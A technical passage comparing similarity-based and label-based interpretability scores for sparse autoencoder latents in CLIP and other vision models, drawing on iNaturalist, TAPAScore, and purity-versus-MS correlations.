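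$$\mathrm{MS}\approx\frac{a}{m}+\Big(1-\frac1m\Big)b$$

The table applies this to four constructed units. It uses *a* = 0.6 throughout, with *b* = 0.1 for related species and *b* = 0 for unrelated ones.

| Constructed unit | Best label | F1 | MS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fires on every photograph of one species | The species | 1 | 0.60 |
| Fires on a random half of those photographs | The species | 0.67 | 0.60 |
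| Fires on every photograph of two unrelated species | Either species | 0.67 | 0.30 |
| Fires on every photograph of ten related species | Their common group | 1 | 0.15 |

The perfect detector for the group has the lowest MS, lower than that of a unit that mixes two unrelated species. F1 measures selectivity correctly in this example, as long as the concept set contains the group. If the set contained only species, the best label would cover a tenth of the unit's images, and the F1 would drop to 0.18.

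Pach and colleagues give a real example of the same pattern. They trained a Matryoshka SAE on iNaturalist, a collection of photographs arranged by species. Its latents are in nested groups of 3, 16, 69, 359 and 1,536, chosen to match the numbers of kingdoms, phyla, classes, orders and families. As in other Matryoshka SAEs, the earliest latents should be the most general.

Pach and colleagues measured how specific a latent is by taking its 16 most activating images and finding the lowest common ancestor of each pair of species. An average ancestor depth of 2 means the species typically share a phylum but not a class, and a depth of 4 means they share an order.

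| Level | New latents | Average taxonomic depth | Average MS | Highest MS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (coarsest) | 3 | 3.33 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 13 | 2.92 | 0.08 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 53 | 3.85 | 0.09 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 290 | 3.86 | 0.16 | 0.69 |
| 4 (finest) | 1,177 | 4.06 | 0.24 | 0.76 |

Average MS quadruples from the coarsest level to the finest, while depth rises by less than one taxonomic rank overall and drops at level 1. The drop may be due to chance, since the first level has only three latents.

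Levels 2 and 3 are more informative because their depths are almost identical, yet average MS rises from 0.09 to 0.16. The difference probably comes from images outside the top 16, since depth uses only the top 16 while MS uses every image that activates the latent. For example, a coarse latent's top images may show birds of one order, while the images that activate it less strongly show a wide range of animals.

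MS therefore partly measures narrowness. A latent for "bird" and a latent for "heron" can be equally selective, but the heron latent will score higher. Replacing one good bird latent with twenty latents for particular kinds of bird will also usually raise an SAE's average MS, whether or not it makes the SAE easier to understand. A fairer method would compare each latent with a perfect detector for its own concept, but that requires labels.

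### Colours and textures

A texture latent has the same problem as a broad concept, because its pattern appears on many kinds of object. Pach and colleagues manually identified latents that respond to polka dots and rainbows. When they raised the activation of one of these latents, the language model LLaVA included the pattern in the titles of scientific articles it was writing. A label score would be the better measure of such a latent, as long as the concept set includes "polka dots" and the probing set shows them on many kinds of object.

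If polka dots appear mostly on dresses, a label score can't distinguish a polka-dot latent from a dress latent. CLIP-Dissect made this kind of error when it labeled a stripe detector "zebra". Klotz and colleagues address the problem by using an image-editing model to change one attribute of a bird, such as its breast pattern from solid to spotted, while leaving its pose, its other attributes and the background unchanged. A latent for spots should switch on after the edit, whatever kind of bird it is.

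Klotz and colleagues call the resulting measure the Targeted Attribute Perturbation Alignment Score (TAPAScore). For each pair of images, each latent matched to the added or removed attribute gets +1 if it switches on, −1 if it switches off and 0 if nothing changes. The score is the average for added attributes minus the average for removed ones, so its maximum is 2, or 1 for COCO, where the edits only remove objects. The bird set has 2,933 pairs and the COCO set 2,534. People reviewed every COCO pair but only some of the bird pairs, and they estimate that about 10% of the unreviewed bird pairs contain faulty edits.

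TAPAScore fell almost to zero for untrained SAEs and random activations. For TopK SAEs trained on CLIP's representations of birds, the matching score rose with the number of latents up to 2,048, while TAPAScore peaked early and then fell sharply. The larger SAEs contained latents that correlated with an attribute in ordinary photographs but did not respond properly when only that attribute changed. The two measures correlated positively across all the SAEs tested on birds, but on COCO the correlation was close to zero when several latents could represent an object and negative with one latent per object. A label score can thus correctly indicate that a texture latent responds to a coherent set of images even when the label names the wrong property.

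Groups of latents don't solve every such problem. Klotz and colleagues give the example of "striped belly", which an SAE might divide into one latent for stripes and another for bellies. Their method combines latents with OR, so a group of these two would also fire on plain bellies. Detecting a striped belly requires AND. OR works better when the latents cover different cases of one attribute, such as striped bellies on different kinds of bird.

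### Multimodal neurons

In 2021, Goh and colleagues described multimodal neurons in CLIP. Each one responds to photographs of a subject, drawings of it and its written name, so the images that activate it share a subject but look very different.

Suppose that a neuron responds equally to photographs of spiders, drawings of spiders and pictures of the word "spider". If DINOv2 gives images of the same kind a similarity of 0.6 and images of different kinds a similarity of 0, the neuron's MS is about 0.2. A unit that mixes three unrelated objects would score the same. These numbers are invented, but a low similarity between the written word and the animal is plausible because DINOv2 learned from images without captions.

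If the intended concept is spiders in any form, including the written word, the low similarity is misleading and a high label score is right. But label scores would disagree about the written word. Annotators who outline objects would not mark it as a spider, so an IoU based on their labels would count it as a false positive. CLIP-Dissect would probably count it as a match, because CLIP's own image encoder connects the written word with the animal. Checking whether the unit is selective would also require showing it other written words, since a unit that fires on any text responds to two concepts, spiders and writing.

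Qin and colleagues use "multimodal" in a different sense. They found that most features of their sparse CLIP model fire for both images and text, but they supplied the text through the text encoder, not as words in an image. A feature can therefore be multimodal in their sense without responding to written words in photographs. Scores such as MS and Clarity compare only images, so they do not measure whether the text that activates a feature matches the images that activate it.

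### CLIP as a judge of its own units

The spider neuron also shows why scoring CLIP with CLIP may be circular. If CLIP represents two things as similar, its units are likely to respond to both, and a score computed with CLIP will then rate the combination as coherent. This is harmless when the two things belong together. But if CLIP fails to distinguish two species of bird, a latent that mixes them will wrongly score as pure.

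CLIP already determines a unit's name when the name comes from CLIP-Dissect or a decoder vector. *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) computes its interpretability score by averaging each neuron's highest CLIP-Dissect value, so the evaluation also depends directly on CLIP. For similarity-based scores, CLIP can be the outside encoder. Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini (2026), in *Beyond the Hard Budget*, compute MS with the same model whose representations the SAE decomposes, reasoning that similarity should be measured in the space that the SAE works in.

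In that case, part of the score follows from geometry. Suppose a latent fires on images whose embeddings lie at least a distance *t* beyond the average along one direction, and the images have nothing else in common. Their average embedding then also lies at least *t* beyond the overall average in that direction. MS is approximately the squared length of the average embedding, so if the direction is perpendicular to the overall average,

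$$\mathrm{MS}\;\gtrsim\;\mathrm{MS}_{\text{random}}+t^2$$

With *t* = 0.3, the latent scores at least 0.09 higher than random pairs, even if a person sees no resemblance between the images. This minimum isn't guaranteed with a separate encoder. Filus and Pokuciński, who also use each model as its own encoder, report CLIP latents with fairly high MS whose images look diverse. This geometric effect is only one possible cause, because CLIP's anisotropy also raises all its scores.

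Defenders of MS can reply that the result does not depend on CLIP. Pach and colleagues computed the scores with DINOv2 and with CLIP ViT-B, a smaller model from the same family as the one under study. The latents had a higher average score than the raw neurons under both encoders, in all five layers, for both types of SAE and all six expansion factors. The two encoders still agree with human raters at similar rates when pairs are grouped by CLIP's scores instead of DINOv2's. For score differences of 0.1 to 0.2, raters agreed with CLIP's ranking in 81% of cases and with DINOv2's in 77%, and above 0.3 the rates were the same.

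This reply is good evidence that the average latent fires on images that resemble one another even when similarity is measured without CLIP. It is weaker evidence about raw neurons, because they fire on so many images that their MS stays close to that of random image pairs whichever encoder is used.

Matching averages also do not show that the encoders score the same individual latents highly. DINOv2 could give a latent for spotted objects a low score and CLIP could give it a high one without changing the order of the averages. The two encoders may share a bias, such as grouping images by object, in which case using both would not reveal the error.

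DINOv2 can't replace CLIP for label scores because it has no text encoder. Oikarinen and Weng note that other image-text models can, without changes to their algorithm. This would reduce the influence of CLIP's mistakes, but a replacement that also learned from captions might repeat some of them. Klotz and colleagues' matching scores use human annotations, which are more independent of CLIP, and trained CLIP SAEs still scored much higher than untrained ones. This result supports the claim that SAE training finds nameable concepts, and it doesn't rely on CLIP to do the scoring. However, the test did not include raw neurons.

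### How strongly the scores correlate

No published study appears to report a correlation between a label-based and a similarity-based score over individual CLIP units. Filus and Pokuciński correlate their Tversky score with MS over single latents, but neither score uses labels. Klotz and colleagues correlate two label-based measures. Taxonomic depth and average MS on iNaturalist have a correlation of 0.73, but this covers only five levels and could easily be due to chance.

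Jacquier and colleagues report both kinds of score for the same SAEs, so one can calculate a correlation from their averages. They trained SAEs with 8,192 latents on CLIP, on SigLIP2 (another model trained on images and captions) and on a vision transformer trained with class labels. The number of latents active per image, *K*, was 32, 64 or 128. For each model and *K*, they compared an ordinary TopK SAE with two variants that add a sparsity penalty, which gives 27 sets of results on ImageNet.

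The label-based score is class purity, which has two versions. Binary purity is the share of a latent's activating images that belong to the most common class among them. Weighted purity uses the same class but gives stronger activations more weight. Both are forms of precision, so neither counts images of the class that fail to activate the latent. The table shows the correlation of each with average MS.

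| SAEs included | Binary purity and MS | Weighted purity and MS |
|---|---|---|
| 9 trained on CLIP | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 9 trained on SigLIP2 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| 9 trained on the supervised transformer | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| All 27 | 0.67 | 0.24 |

The two scores rank the SAEs almost identically within each model but agree much less across models. With *K* = 32 and no additional penalty, the supervised transformer has the lowest MS (0.35, compared with 0.50 for CLIP and 0.59 for SigLIP2) but the highest weighted purity (0.42, compared with 0.29 and 0.36). Each model serves as its own encoder for MS, so the three MS scales have different baselines. Purity also favours the supervised transformer if its training classes resemble those in the test. Neither score reliably shows which of the three models has the most selective latents.

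The strong correlations within each model come partly from *K*. With 8,192 latents and *K* = 32, the average latent fires on 195 of the 50,000 validation images. A class has only 50 images, so the binary purity of such a latent can't exceed 0.26. The limit falls to 0.13 for *K* = 64 and 0.06 for *K* = 128. Without the additional penalty, the supervised transformer's average purities are 0.24, 0.13 and 0.07, close to these limits. An average can slightly exceed the limit because some latents fire less often than average. MS also tends to fall as more latents are active, so changing *K* tends to move both scores in the same direction.

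At fixed *K*, the penalty on activations that narrowly miss the top *K* raised MS, binary purity and weighted purity in all nine combinations of model and *K*, so the two kinds of score agree on something besides the number of active latents. But they may agree partly because both are higher for narrower concepts. A perfect dog detector that fires equally on all 118 dog classes in ImageNet would have a binary purity below 0.01 and probably a low MS as well.

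Correlations between averages can also be much higher than correlations between single latents, because averaging over thousands of latents hides cases such as the koala duplicates or the polka dots. The user-study benchmark that Pach and colleagues describe could be used to calculate the missing correlation for individual units, because ImageNet's class labels are available for the images in its activation file. One could find the class or broader category with the highest F1 for each unit and correlate that F1 with the unit's MS, separately for raw neurons and latents. Broader categories such as "dog" and "animal" are important because, with only the 1,000 class names, narrow units would get higher scores on both measures.
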